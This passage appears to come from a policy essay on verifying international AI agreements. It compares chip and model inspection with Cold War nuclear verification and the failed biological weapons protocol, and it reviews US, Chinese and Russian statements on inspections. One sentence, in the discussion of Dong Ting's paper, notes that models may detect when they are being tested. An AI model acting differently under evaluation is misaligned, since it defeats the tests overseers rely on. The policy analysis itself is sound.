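The earthquake sensors are a better model for the near future. Scientists were running them before their governments agreed on any treaty that relied on them, so politicians could later see that a foreign instrument on Soviet soil did no harm.

### When Washington refused the inspectors

The United States has itself rejected inspection. In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits to the ban. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed. He argued that the protocol would not reliably catch cheats and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk.

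Mahley feared much the same consequence as the Soviet diplomats had, though he did not call the inspectors spies. He also argued that a visit might expose a factory's commercial methods without showing whether it was making a vaccine or a weapon, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for either. AI inspectors would have a similar difficulty, since a company can use the same chips for a medical model and a hacking model.

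China and Russia have since called for talks on a binding protocol to resume. Like the United States, they support or oppose verification depending on what inspectors might find and who would suffer most from exposure.

In September 2025 Donald Trump promised the UN an AI system to verify the biological weapons ban. The proposal does not seem to have led to a public design or a negotiating text. AI could search scientific papers, trade records and satellite pictures for signs of a weapons programme, but a government would still have to let someone examine the suspicious laboratory, a step Washington refused in 2001. If the system used only information gathered from outside, accused governments could dismiss its findings as American intelligence. Trump's offer to check other countries' biology with AI also did not include letting them check American AI.

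### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Many of the works that Hatz reviewed warn against copying nuclear institutions. Uranium is a radioactive material, whereas chips give off no radiation and models are only files. Scrapping missiles reduces a country's arsenal, but a company that deletes a dangerous model may have kept a copy on a pocket-sized drive. Once somebody publishes a model's weights, inspectors cannot recover them.

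Secrets may also be harder to protect when inspectors visit a data centre. An inspector could measure neutrons from a warhead without learning how to build one, but the data centre traffic that would show what a company was doing might contain the product itself. Methods that reveal only a match or a mismatch are meant to solve this problem, though governments have not yet relied on them for anything comparable.

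Competing private companies do most AI development. They replace models within months, while the missile treaty gave each side three years to destroy its weapons. Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has convinced them all of the danger, as the destruction of Hiroshima did with nuclear weapons.

Some of these differences matter less if inspectors concentrate on chips. The largest training runs need thousands of advanced chips, which few factories can make. Hatz cites earlier work by Mauricio Baker, which argued that this could make verifying AI no harder than what nuclear negotiators had managed. Even where the nuclear comparison fails, Baruch's plan is a warning to American officials that a rival will not see an agreement as fair if it preserves their lead, whatever they say about safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to inviting that objection when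 he told CNBC that he doubted the AI talks would be happening if China were ahead, as Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reported.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that governments are wrong to wait for trust, because cold war negotiators built their system of checks without it. He wants independent testers to repeat one another's results and AI systems to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. He accepts that the cold war precedent has limits. Models change quickly and may detect that they are being tested, so a single certificate would give little assurance.

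Others would avoid anything resembling arms control for now. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on subjects such as cybersecurity and unreliable systems, leaving export controls aside. This would be much easier to start and would expose few secrets, but it could not reassure a government that feared its rival was secretly training a more dangerous model.

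### What officials have said about checking limits

No senior official in Washington, Beijing or Moscow appears to have publicly offered to let foreigners verify a limit on their own country's AI development. Their statements have been vaguer or about something else.

American officials have discussed sharing AI testing methods with China. On 10 November 2026 Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. This could teach each side what the other considers a good test, but neither would have to show that its companies had passed one.

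Two months earlier, Bessent had ruled out a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that Chinese cooperation might change this calculation. If Bessent's objection was about Chinese behaviour, verification would be the obvious answer, but he did not ask for it.

Beijing has not said publicly whether foreigners could examine Chinese models under its proposed UN testing system. MIRI looked for signs of Chinese willingness to cooperate, and its July 2026 memo quotes officials on monitoring, early warning and a "stop button". None of the statements it collected mentions verifying another country's compliance.

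The closest thing to a Chinese position came from Yuyuantantian, an account that Bloomberg describes as a frequent channel for official thinking. The post that attacked Claude also demanded that Washington subject American companies to third-party audits before substantive talks, and mentioned "joint testing and possible regulation" of truly harmful capabilities. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks the United States has mostly met the demand for audits. It cites state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require audits from 2028. That seems generous, because the federal government's arrangements for checking models were secret, and Beijing cannot verify audits conducted in secret.

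Chinese scholars have been more specific than their government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examines verification through oversight, proof and infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. The paper shows that Chinese experts can discuss inspection openly, but it does not commit Beijing to accepting inspections.

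Russia has been clearest in its opposition, at least on military AI. In a paper submitted to UN consultations in June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) warned against "arbitrary international oversight" and said that states should exchange information "exclusively on a voluntary basis". It would leave the regulation of private companies to each country. It also rejected any discussion of whether people can trace and explain what a military system did, which an investigator would need to know after an attack. A year earlier, it had seen no convincing reason for any new limits on weapons that use AI. Russian leaders seem to have said nothing publicly about verifying limits on training civilian models.

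Even so, the June paper lists ways to keep weapons under human control, including limits on their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate. Russia thus accepts that some of the limits sought by supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty are sensible practice, but insists that each government set its own limits.
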